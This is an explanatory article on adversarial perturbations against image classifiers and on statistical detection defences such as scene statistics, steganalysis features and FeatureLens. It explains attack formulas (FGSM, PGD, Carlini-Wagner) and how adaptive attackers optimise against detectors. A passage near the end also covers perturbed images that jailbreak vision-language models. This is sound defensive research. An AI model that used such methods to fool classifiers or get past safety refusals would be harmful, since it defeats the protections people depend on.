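# Image statistics and physical image properties as defences against adversarial perturbations

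## Adversarial perturbations and the image properties they change

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called parameters, are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make such a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the term "adversarial example", meaning the altered image, to around 2014, although researchers had been fooling spam filters by editing e-mails since 2004. The image work stood out because the changes were so small. In the best-known illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of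 a panda "gibbon" after a perturbation too faint to notice is added.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition that requires the classifier's label to change while a human annotator's label stays the same. Researchers can't consult an annotator at every step of a calculation, so they limit the size of the change instead. The usual limit, called the budget and written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, for example 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel value is the red, green or blue value of one pixel, and any number of these values can change. This budget bounds the L∞ norm of the perturbation. Some attacks instead use the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between two images, or L0, the number of pixels altered.

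Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these distances measures human perception exactly. The distances also do not distinguish a change of brightness from a change of colour, or a smooth change from a speckled one. Real photographs have strong regularities in brightness, colour and smoothness, and one family of defences uses them to detect or remove perturbations.

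### Computing a perturbation from the gradient

Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for image x departs from the correct label y. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the amount by which the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each parameter. It can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker uses this gradient to change the pixel values in a direction that raises the loss, while keeping the parameters fixed.

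Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so with ε = 8 every pixel value rises or falls by 8, or stays the same in the rare case that its gradient is zero. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range of 0 to 255, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes in its account of the method. To push the image towards a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

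Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why so slight a change matters. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though the limit on each value's change stays the same. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its expected contribution to the sum is zero. If the weights all have the same magnitude, random changes of ±ε typically shift the sum by about εm√n. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the aligned perturbation therefore shifts the sum roughly 55 times as much as random noise with the same limit.

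Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and their tests supported this. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a budget of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A network with more layers got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large enough for anyone to see the change. The change to the panda image was far smaller, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

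One step is fast but crude, since the gradient at the original image is only a rough guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point inside the budget and argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. As evidence, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

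Mądry and colleagues found that the perturbations behind those losses, each a local maximum of the loss, lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, at angles close to 90 degrees. A single image therefore has many quite different perturbations that do similar damage. An attacker who also has to avoid some statistical trace may have plenty to choose from, so it is risky to treat the trace left by one attack as a property of all attacks.

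Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage within it, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change δ that causes it:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is one of the three distances above. The function f falls to zero or below exactly when the network assigns the target label t. Their preferred version compares the network's raw class scores Z, before their conversion into probabilities:

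f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

With κ = 0, the term stops falling once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and a larger κ rewards a wider margin. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, solving the minimisation again for each value it tries. A change of variables keeps pixel values inside the valid range, and a last step rounds them to whole numbers, as an image file requires. This rounding matters because the changes can be small enough for it to remove them. In an extreme case on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Carlini and Wagner changed a network's classification by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

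FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full perturbation budget. An L2 attack can change pixels across the image by different amounts, while an L0 attack changes fewer pixels by larger amounts.

### Brightness, colour and local structure

The networks in these experiments take red, green and blue values as input. Carlini and Wagner say that they do not convert images to HSV, a colour space with separate axes for hue, saturation and value. The three channels of a pixel are therefore separate inputs when the gradient is computed, and neither FGSM nor PGD requires them to change together. An analyst has to convert the image afterwards to see how a perturbation changes its brightness or colour.

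Luminance (Y) is the brightness of a pixel as a weighted sum of its channels. The standard weights, in ITU's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a document of the United Nations agency for telecommunications, are:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Green counts for more than half and blue for about a ninth. Chrominance carries the colour that remains once brightness has been separated out, in two channels that the ITU standard builds from scaled differences:

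Cb = (B − Y) / 1.772 and Cr = (R − Y) / 1.402

Studio equipment then shifts and rescales all three numbers, which doesn't affect the argument. This Y is strictly "luma", because the formula applies to channel values that have been gamma-corrected, as they are in cameras and image files. Gamma correction is a curve that gives dark tones more of the scale. Imatest, a maker of image-testing software, gives luminance as the same kind of sum over linear channel values, and lists other weights (0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722) for a newer standard. *YUV and luminance harmful* criticises a textbook for equating the two, and most work on adversarial images calls both "luminance". The difference matters for physical models because, under ITU's curve, raising a grey value from 204 to 212 represents between three and four times as much additional light as raising one from 51 to 59.

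Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. In HSV it is the gap between the largest and smallest channel, relative to the largest:

S = (max − min) / max

A muted brown pixel with the values (120, 100, 80) has Y = 103.7 and S = 0.333. The table shows the results of three changes to it, each using a budget of exactly 8.

| Change | New pixel | Y | Cb | Cr | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (120, 100, 80) | 103.7 | −13.4 | 11.6 | 0.333 |
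| (+8, +8, +8) | (128, 108, 88) | 111.7 | −13.4 | 11.6 | 0.313 |
| (+8, +8, −8) | (128, 108, 72) | 109.9 | −21.4 | 12.9 | 0.438 |
| (+8, −8, +8) | (128, 92, 88) | 102.3 | −8.1 | 18.3 | 0.313 |

Adding 8 to every channel raises brightness by 8 and leaves chrominance unchanged, but saturation drops slightly because the largest channel is now larger. Reversing the sign of the blue change barely affects brightness, because blue has little weight in it, but raises saturation by almost a third. The last change barely alters brightness but shifts both chrominance channels, and it gives the same saturation as the uniform change. A detector that measures only one of these quantities can miss a change that is obvious in another.

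Saturation is also unstable in dark pixels. Applying the same perturbation of (+8, +8, −8) to a near-black pixel (12, 10, 8) gives (20, 18, 0) and raises S from 0.333 to 1. A defence that relies on saturation has to account for this instability, or shadows will dominate its measurements.

All of these are properties of single pixels. Local structure means the statistical relations between a pixel and its neighbours, including edges, texture and smoothness. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky all have a brightness of 100, and a perturbation changes them to 108, 92, 108 and 92. Their average is still 100, so a measure of overall brightness does not change, but each pixel now differs from the next by 16. In terms of frequency, the rate at which values vary across the image, the perturbation has added energy at the highest frequency the pixel grid can hold. The same perturbation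 would be much harder to detect in grass or gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ by that much.

### Attackers and error rates

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker takes into account. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) sorts attackers by access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, a grey-box attacker knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the defence, and a white-box attacker knows both. Many papers also use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to a classifier that has no separate defence.

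The terms "defence-unaware" and "adaptive" avoid the ambiguity. A defence-unaware attacker may know the classifier but does not take the detector or denoiser into account. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation against both the classifier and the defence. Against a denoiser g, the attacker follows the gradient of L(θ, g(x), y) instead of L(θ, x, y), so that the perturbation still works after denoising. Against a detector with a suspicion score d, the attacker can maximise L(θ, x, y) − λ·d(x), where λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. An attack that runs ordinary PGD against the classifier alone is not adaptive, even if the attacker has the detector's code, and it is a weak test of the detector.

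The usual score for defences that aim at a correct label is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The score depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it at a budget of 8. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can establish only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a bound too loose to be useful.

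Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector will catch 95 attacks and raise 495 false alarms, so about five in six of its alarms will be wrong. Kherchouche and colleagues complain that existing detectors achieve high accuracy but reject many legitimate images.

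### Three views of the defence

"Physics-inspired" is a loose label for three kinds of defence. The first uses filters derived from diffusion equations, which describe how heat spreads through a material. The main example is anisotropic diffusion, which smooths an image but slows down at edges. The second uses models of how a camera forms an image from light. The third uses generative models that learn to reverse a noising process, turning noise back into images one step at a time. Other defences do not use physics and rely on natural scene statistics, which are regularities that photographs of the real world tend to share.

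Three views compete over whether any of this works:

- Perturbations leave a trace: they disturb the statistics of an image enough for a detector to tell it from a clean one.
- Perturbations can be removed: a filter or a model of natural images can take out enough of the change to restore the correct label.
- Either defence works only against an attacker who ignores it.

Kherchouche and colleagues hold the first two views together, and their system passes whatever its detector flags to a denoiser. They also accept much of the third view when it is applied to other people's work, writing that almost all existing defences fail against new or stronger attacks, especially when the attacker knows the details. The disagreement is about whether an attacker can fool the classifier without also disturbing the statistic, or without the filter undoing the change. Knowing the defence helps the attacker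 little if the two effects necessarily occur together, but an adaptive attacker can separate them if they only happen to coincide in perturbations that nobody designed to avoid this.

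## Detecting perturbations from local structure

The best evidence that adversarial perturbations leave a detectable trace comes from the relations between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar because they show the same surface or object. FGSM and PGD do not require the changes they make to neighbouring pixels to be similar.

Perturbations are easiest to detect in flat areas of an image. Suppose an attacker raises or lowers each pixel value by 8, choosing the sign at random for each pixel. These changes have a standard deviation of 8, and because they are unrelated to the image, their variance adds to the variance already there. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation rises to √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1, which is eight times its original value. In a patch of gravel with a standard deviation of 30, it rises to √(30² + 8²),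 or about 31, an increase of only 3.5%.

Steganography, the hiding of messages in slightly altered images, uses the same arithmetic. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes one measure of how conspicuous a change is, the square of the change divided by the local variance. A change of 8 scores 64 in the sky and 0.07 in the gravel.

### Natural scene statistics

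Kherchouche and colleagues built their detector on a statistical model that other researchers had developed for judging image quality. It begins by comparing each pixel with its surroundings:

Î(i,j) = (I(i,j) − μ(i,j)) / (σ(i,j) + c)

Here I(i,j) is the pixel's intensity. The local mean μ and local standard deviation σ are computed over the 7-by-7 block centred on the pixel, with more weight on nearer pixels, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. The result measures how far the pixel's intensity is above or below the local mean, in units of the local standard deviation. For a clean photograph, a histogram of these values is roughly bell-shaped. Kherchouche and colleagues show one photograph whose histogram loses that shape under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

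Dividing by σ largely cancels the sky's rise in standard deviation from 1 to 8.1, so the detector has to rely on the changed pattern of the values. In the perturbed sky, most normalised values lie near +1 or −1 instead of clustering around 0. The random changes also weaken the correlation between neighbouring pixels' deviations. If that correlation was 0.5 in the clean sky, it falls to 0.5 × 1/65, or about 0.008. In the gravel, the same correlation falls only to 0.5 × 900/964, or about 0.47.

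To measure this agreement, the detector multiplies each normalised value by that of a neighbour, in four directions: to the right, below, and along the two diagonals. A product is positive when both pixels lie on the same side of their local means. The detector now has five histograms, one of the normalised values and four of the products, and it summarises each by fitting a curve. For the normalised values the curve is a generalised Gaussian:

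f(x) = β / (2α Γ(1/β)) · exp(−(|x|/α)^β)

The parameter β sets the curve's shape. A value of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and a smaller value gives a sharper peak with longer tails. The width α follows from β and the variance, and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Moment matching fits the curve by choosing the β and variance that give it the same basic averages as the data. The fitted β and variance are the first two features.

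Histograms of the products are lopsided, so Kherchouche and colleagues fit a version of the curve with a separate width on each side of zero. They record its mean, shape, and left and right variances for each of four directions, which adds 16 features for a total of 18. The mean can be calculated from the other three numbers, so the 18 features contain at most 14 independent measurements.

A support vector machine (SVM) then labels the image clean or adversarial. An SVM is a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points, and a kernel function, here a sigmoid, lets the boundary curve. Kherchouche and colleagues used three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contains 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. For each dataset, they trained the SVM on only 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD images made from them.

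The detector caught every FGSM and PGD image on all three datasets, and every Carlini-Wagner image except on Tiny-ImageNet, where it caught 98%. It wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean images on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The budget for FGSM and PGD on colour images was 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or just under 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These tests counted only perturbed images that had fooled the classifier. Kherchouche and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box, but the attacks targeted only the classifier. In their one test against an attacker who knew about the defence, the attack took account of the BM3D denoiser paired with the detector but did not have to evade the detector itself.

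The scene-statistics detector did much worse in a later comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight detectors under the same conditions. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the scene-statistics detector. The table gives the share of adversarial images that this detector caught. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and DeepFool is an attack that moves an image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary.

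| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 16 | 93.2% | 99.95% | 83.7% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 8 | 57.1% | 95.5% | 58.2% |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 13.7% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 27.5% | 11.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepFool | 50.2% | 58.8% | 27.2% |
| Average over all attacks tested | 47.9% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 0.5% | 21.8% |

The detector flagged images perturbed by the L2 version of PGD about as often as clean ones on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the changes were so small. If the L2 budget of 0.5 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, spreading it over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives a typical change of only 2.3 on the scale of 0 to 255. In the sky patch, that would raise the deviation from 1 to 2.5 instead of 8.1.

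For L∞ PGD at a budget of 8, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% in the original paper to 57%. The budgets were almost the same, so perturbation size does not explain the drop. The two studies may have differed in their classifiers and in which perturbed images they counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet to noisy images in the training data. This fits the method, since noise in a photograph disrupts the agreement between neighbouring pixels, as a perturbation does. They suggest training the detector with noisy images labelled as clean, and with perturbations computed on several models.

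Even so, *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) uses the scene-statistics detector as its baseline because it had the best overall scores among existing detectors on a harder test, in which a defender faces several kinds of attack at once. It was also much faster to train, taking three and a half minutes in that paper's timings, compared with an hour and three quarters for just one of the detectors that the new method combines.

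### Features from steganalysis

Specialists had studied steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, for years before adversarial images attracted attention. Goodfellow and colleagues likened adversarial examples to accidental steganography. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took up the comparison in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* and applied two standard sets of steganalysis features to ImageNet photographs.

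The smaller set, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), describes how one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another. Moving along a row, the method subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, giving a sequence of differences A. It then estimates the probability of each value, given the two values before it:

M(x, y, z) = P( A(i,j+2) = x | A(i,j+1) = y, A(i,j) = z )

The method considers only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 combinations. It repeats the count in eight directions, then averages the horizontal and vertical results into one set of 343 features and the diagonal results into another, for a total of 686.

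In a perfectly even sky, neighbouring pixels all differ by 0, so two zero differences in a row are always followed by a third. If each pixel value is then randomly raised or lowered by 8, two zeros in a row mean that three adjacent pixels changed in the same direction. The fourth changes in that direction only half the time, so the probability of a third zero drops from 1 to 0.5.

The larger set is the Spatial Rich Model, with 34,671 features. It uses 45 rules to predict a pixel from its neighbours, and subtracts the actual value from the prediction to get a residual. The simplest rule predicts that a pixel equals the one next to it, while others take the smallest or largest of up to five residuals. The method rounds the residuals to a few levels, then counts how often each combination of four adjacent values occurs. The residuals contain little of the image's content, so a weak perturbation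 is easier to detect in them.

Liu and colleagues also gave more weight in the counts to the pixels that an attacker seems most likely to alter. To estimate the weights for the gradient-based attacks, they averaged the absolute value of the loss gradient at each pixel over 100 randomly chosen target classes. In the enhanced Rich Model, each group of four residuals adds the largest of its four weights to the count instead of adding 1. This weighting doesn't suit FGSM well, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full perturbation budget, however small the gradient. It also requires access to the classifier, unlike the plain features.

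Liu and colleagues perturbed 40,000 ImageNet photographs to fool VGG-16, then a widely used network. They trained each detector on one attack and tested it on the same attack. Each detector was an ensemble of linear discriminants, simple rules that each use a random subset of the features. Each cell below gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Attack | SPAM | Spatial Rich Model | Enhanced Rich Model |
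|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.4% / 0.7% |
| FGSM, budget 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, budget 2 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

Even the 686 SPAM features caught about 94% of images perturbed with a budget of 2, a change invisible to most people. Detection was harder with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which are both designed to find small perturbations, but the larger feature set reversed much of the drop in detection. An earlier detector that uses the network's internal activity did little better than chance on the Carlini-Wagner images.

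Every figure in the table applies only when the defender knows the attack in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running a series of detectors, each trained on a common attack, but false alarms would then accumulate. A service that used four enhanced detectors, one each for FGSM at budget 2, iterated FGSM at budget 2, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, would wrongly flag between 7.7% and 17.5% of clean images, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

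Liu and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, far too few for the method's 34,671 counts. Scene statistics suit small images better because they consist of only 18 numbers, which take much less data to estimate.

Bonnet and colleagues object that the experiment paired an obsolete classifier with outdated hand-made features. Modern steganalysis uses deep networks that avoid pooling, a step that merges neighbouring values and blurs out weak signals. Attackers have better tools too, and Bonnet and colleagues conclude from their own experiment, which set attackers against defenders, that steganography helps attackers more. Liu and colleagues had argued that attackers could not directly apply their usual methods to a detector that was not a neural network, but they left the problem of attacking such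 a detector open.

### Principal components and combined features

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a single number in an early version of the same idea. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a set of images varies and ranks them by how much variation each accounts for. Whitening then divides an image's coefficient on each pattern by that pattern's usual standard deviation, so a small change along a pattern that normally varies little produces a large value.

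If two neighbouring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, their principal components are their sum and their difference, and the sum has 39 times the variance of the difference. After whitening, a perturbation that moves the pixels in opposite directions is √39, or about 6.2, times as large as one of the same original size that moves them together. In whole images, too, the low-ranked components tend to hold fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

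Hendrycks and Gimpel used the variance of the lowest-ranked coefficients as their only feature. For CIFAR-10, these were the coefficients from the 2,500th onwards, out of 3,072. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC was 100% for single-step perturbations on all three datasets. For iterated perturbations, it was 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST.

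On MNIST, every single-step image lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Much of this distance probably comes from the black borders around the digits. Pixels that are black in almost every training image have almost no variance, so whitening greatly magnifies any change to them. Few photographs have an area nearly as flat as these borders.

Unlike most designers of detectors, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own. They added a penalty to the attacker's loss that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the clean average. With this penalty, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. The search may have failed only because it was weak, and Liu and colleagues later described the detector as effective only on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that attackers could game any narrow measure, and recommended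 combining several detectors.

A perturbation can make an image's statistics less extreme. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, examined outputs from the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The outputs for images perturbed by an optimisation method called L-BFGS had smaller extreme values than those for clean images. Li and Li suggest that the optimisation had weakened strong signals in the original. A detector that checks only for added roughness could miss such a change.

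### FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, bring many such measurements together. Their detector, published in December 2025, computes 51 features from an image and needs no access to the classifier under attack:

- Nine features describe the frequency spectrum. They include the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, the spectrum's entropy (how evenly the energy is spread) and its contrast.
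- Thirty-nine describe brightness gradients, meaning changes from pixel to pixel across the image, which are unrelated to the gradient of the loss. They are the mean, standard deviation and entropy, plus a histogram of directions in 36 bins.
- Two describe edges and texture: the density of edges, and the average response to Gabor filters, which pick out stripes of a given width and direction.
- The last is a maximum mean discrepancy score, which measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

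Yang and colleagues rescale the 51 features to a common range and pass them to one of three small classifiers: an SVM, a neural network with two hidden layers, or XGBoost, which sums the outputs of 100 decision trees. The classifiers have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters.

The experiments used FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images derived from ImageNet. Each attack had 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images. In the table, "same" is the accuracy when training and testing used the same attack. "Other" is the average accuracy on the remaining three attacks and on a mixed test set of all four.

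| Training attack | SVM, same / other | Neural network, same / other | XGBoost, same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.80% / 97.58% | 99.60% / 93.15% | 99.75% / 92.43% |
| PGD | 98.10% / 97.29% | 99.40% / 95.18% | 99.85% / 94.72% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.40% / 94.95% | 99.50% / 94.60% | 99.70% / 95.49% |
| DAmageNet | 98.16% / 97.91% | 99.62% / 93.77% | 99.50% / 98.08% |

FeatureLens's accuracy on matched attacks ranges from 97.80% to 99.85%. Accuracy on other attacks matters more, because a defender seldom knows which attack to expect. Yang and colleagues compared FeatureLens with two detectors that use the classifier's behaviour. The better of these scored 98% to 99% on matched attacks but averaged about 85% on the others, well below any version of FeatureLens.

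Yang and colleagues credit XGBoost with the best overall transfer between attacks, but their table supports this only for AUC. The plain SVM has higher accuracy, averaging 96.9% over the four training attacks compared with 95.2% for XGBoost. The two measures differ because XGBoost ranks images well, but its threshold for separating clean from adversarial images is wrong for an unfamiliar attack. When trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, it had an AUC of 99.25% but an accuracy of only 89.84%. A defender would need examples of the new attack to correct the threshold, which weakens the claim that the detector can handle unseen attacks.

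Yang and colleagues also describe their use of DAmageNet inconsistently. They say they excluded it from training and kept it for testing, but their results include detectors trained on it.

Yang and colleagues also tested images made to misdirect vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The perturbation in these images, combined with a malicious prompt, makes the model produce answers it should refuse to give. The detector's accuracy was 86.82% at a budget of 16, 92.41% at 32, 94.83% at 64 and 98.20% with no limit. The smallest of these budgets is twice the usual 8. Each level used 500 clean and 500 perturbed images, with a fifth held back for testing. With 200 test images, the lowest figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues mention both a training split and a pre-trained detector, so it isn't clear whether the detector had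 already been trained on images of this kind.

Yang and colleagues did not test FeatureLens against an adaptive attacker. They cite earlier work in which attackers evaded detectors by changing the loss, but every perturbation in their own evaluation came from an attack designed without regard to FeatureLens.

### The separation theorems

Yang and colleagues support their results with two theorems, which they present as proof that clean and adversarial images are geometrically separable. Write φ(x) for the list of features of a clean image x, and φ(x′) for that of its perturbed copy. The first theorem is

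‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ is the change in high-frequency energy and δ₂ is the change in gradient entropy. Both quantities are themselves entries in the feature list, and the squared length of any list of numbers is at least the sum of the squares of two of them. The inequality therefore holds for any change to any image, including one that leaves both features untouched. It sets no minimum for δ₁ or δ₂, so it does not show that an adversarial perturbation has to move them.

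The second theorem states that if the features move by more than the variation within a class, a linear classifier can put x and x′ on opposite sides. The proof constructs it:

w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and b = −w·φ(x) − ½‖w‖²

Substituting the clean image into w·φ + b gives −½‖w‖², and substituting the perturbed copy gives +½‖w‖². The construction is correct, but it only draws the plane halfway between two points, which is possible for any two points that differ. It also requires the clean original, and a defender who had that could just compare the two files.

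A detector needs one boundary that works for all images. Suppose a single feature has the value 10 for one clean image and 11 for another. One perturbation lowers the first to 5, and another raises the second to 16. Both shifts are much larger than the gap between the clean images, so the theorem's condition holds, and a threshold can separate each clean image from its perturbed version. Yet no single threshold puts 10 and 11 on one side and 5 and 16 on the other. Li and Li's images with reduced extreme values suggest that perturbations can move a statistic in either direction.

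None of this casts doubt on the measured accuracies, which came from trained classifiers with curved or stepped boundaries. The support for FeatureLens is therefore entirely experimental, so it depends heavily on how Yang and colleagues prepared the images.

### Differences in file processing

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the clean images in its training set from the perturbed ones, and the perturbation may not be the only difference. Photographs are usually stored as JPEGs, which discard fine detail. An attacker typically decodes the photograph, shrinks it to the classifier's input size, perturbs it, and saves the result in a lossless format. If the clean images skip any of the other steps, a detector can tell the two sets apart without using the perturbation.

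Resizing alone changes local structure. In a row of pixels with brightness values 100, 101, 102 and 103, neighbours differ by 1. Keeping every second pixel leaves 100 and 102, which differ by 2. Shrinking a whole photograph this way changes its edge density, gradients and balance of frequencies, all of which FeatureLens measures.

A detector could also succeed by spotting fractional pixel values if it is trained on unrounded perturbed images and whole-number clean ones. Bonnet and colleagues point out that attacks usually operate on rescaled pixel values, and converting these back to the scale of 0 to 255 gives fractions that no ordinary image file can store. They therefore convert every perturbed image to whole numbers and, since rounding can undo a weak perturbation, check that the result still works as an attack.

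The risk varies between the studies. Kherchouche and colleagues are unlikely to have resized clean and perturbed images differently, because the images within each of their datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) are the same size and they made the perturbed training images from the clean ones. Liu and colleagues also used the same photographs for their clean and perturbed images. Their step sizes and perturbation budgets were whole numbers, so FGSM and its iterated version would keep whole-number pixel values whole, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner would not.

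The question is open for FeatureLens because the main text does not say how Yang and colleagues resized, rounded or compressed either set of images. DAmageNet adds to the doubt, because its creators chose the size and format of its files, and the normal images compared with them may have been processed differently.

The pattern of results is also odd. XGBoost was 99.70% accurate on Carlini-Wagner images, although that attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Liu and colleagues caught only 67.8% of Carlini-Wagner images with 686 SPAM features, which describe local structure in far more detail. FeatureLens was only 86.82% accurate on the jailbreak images, whose budget of 16 allows much larger changes. Different attack settings might explain this, but so might a difference in how the clean and adversarial images in the main datasets were processed, which would also help a detector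 transfer between attacks. On the jailbreak images, accuracy rose with the budget, so the features there must be responding at least partly to the perturbation. Yang and colleagues could test for a processing difference by putting clean images through the attacker's whole procedure with a perturbation of zero and counting how many FeatureLens flags.

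## Whether the differences lie in brightness, colour or frequency

A detector can catch unfamiliar attacks only if they leave the same trace as the attacks in its training data. Brightness, colour and frequency are natural places to look for that trace because anyone can measure them from the image alone. Standard attacks tend to change brightness more than colour, but the balance among these properties also depends on the classifier and the photographs, and an attacker can alter it.

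### The surplus in brightness

*Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) measured how far perturbed photographs lie from their originals in each channel. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, three classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DDN). DDN is an L2 attack that looks for small perturbations, as Carlini-Wagner does, but in fewer steps. The budgets for FGSM and PGD were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.6, 5 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives some of the average distances for DenseNet121.

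| Attack | Y | Cb | Cr | R, G and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 6.40 | 4.27 | 4.30 | 0.26 each |
| FGSM, budget 0.04 | 8.10 | 5.33 | 5.35 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | 6.30 | 4.40 | 4.52 | 0.20 each |
| PGD, budget 0.04 | 9.02 | 6.01 | 6.16 | 0.69 each |
| DDN, 20 iterations | 2.89 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The Y distance was the largest of the three in all 5,000 images. The equal distances in red, green and blue are less informative, at least for FGSM, because it uses the full budget in every channel.

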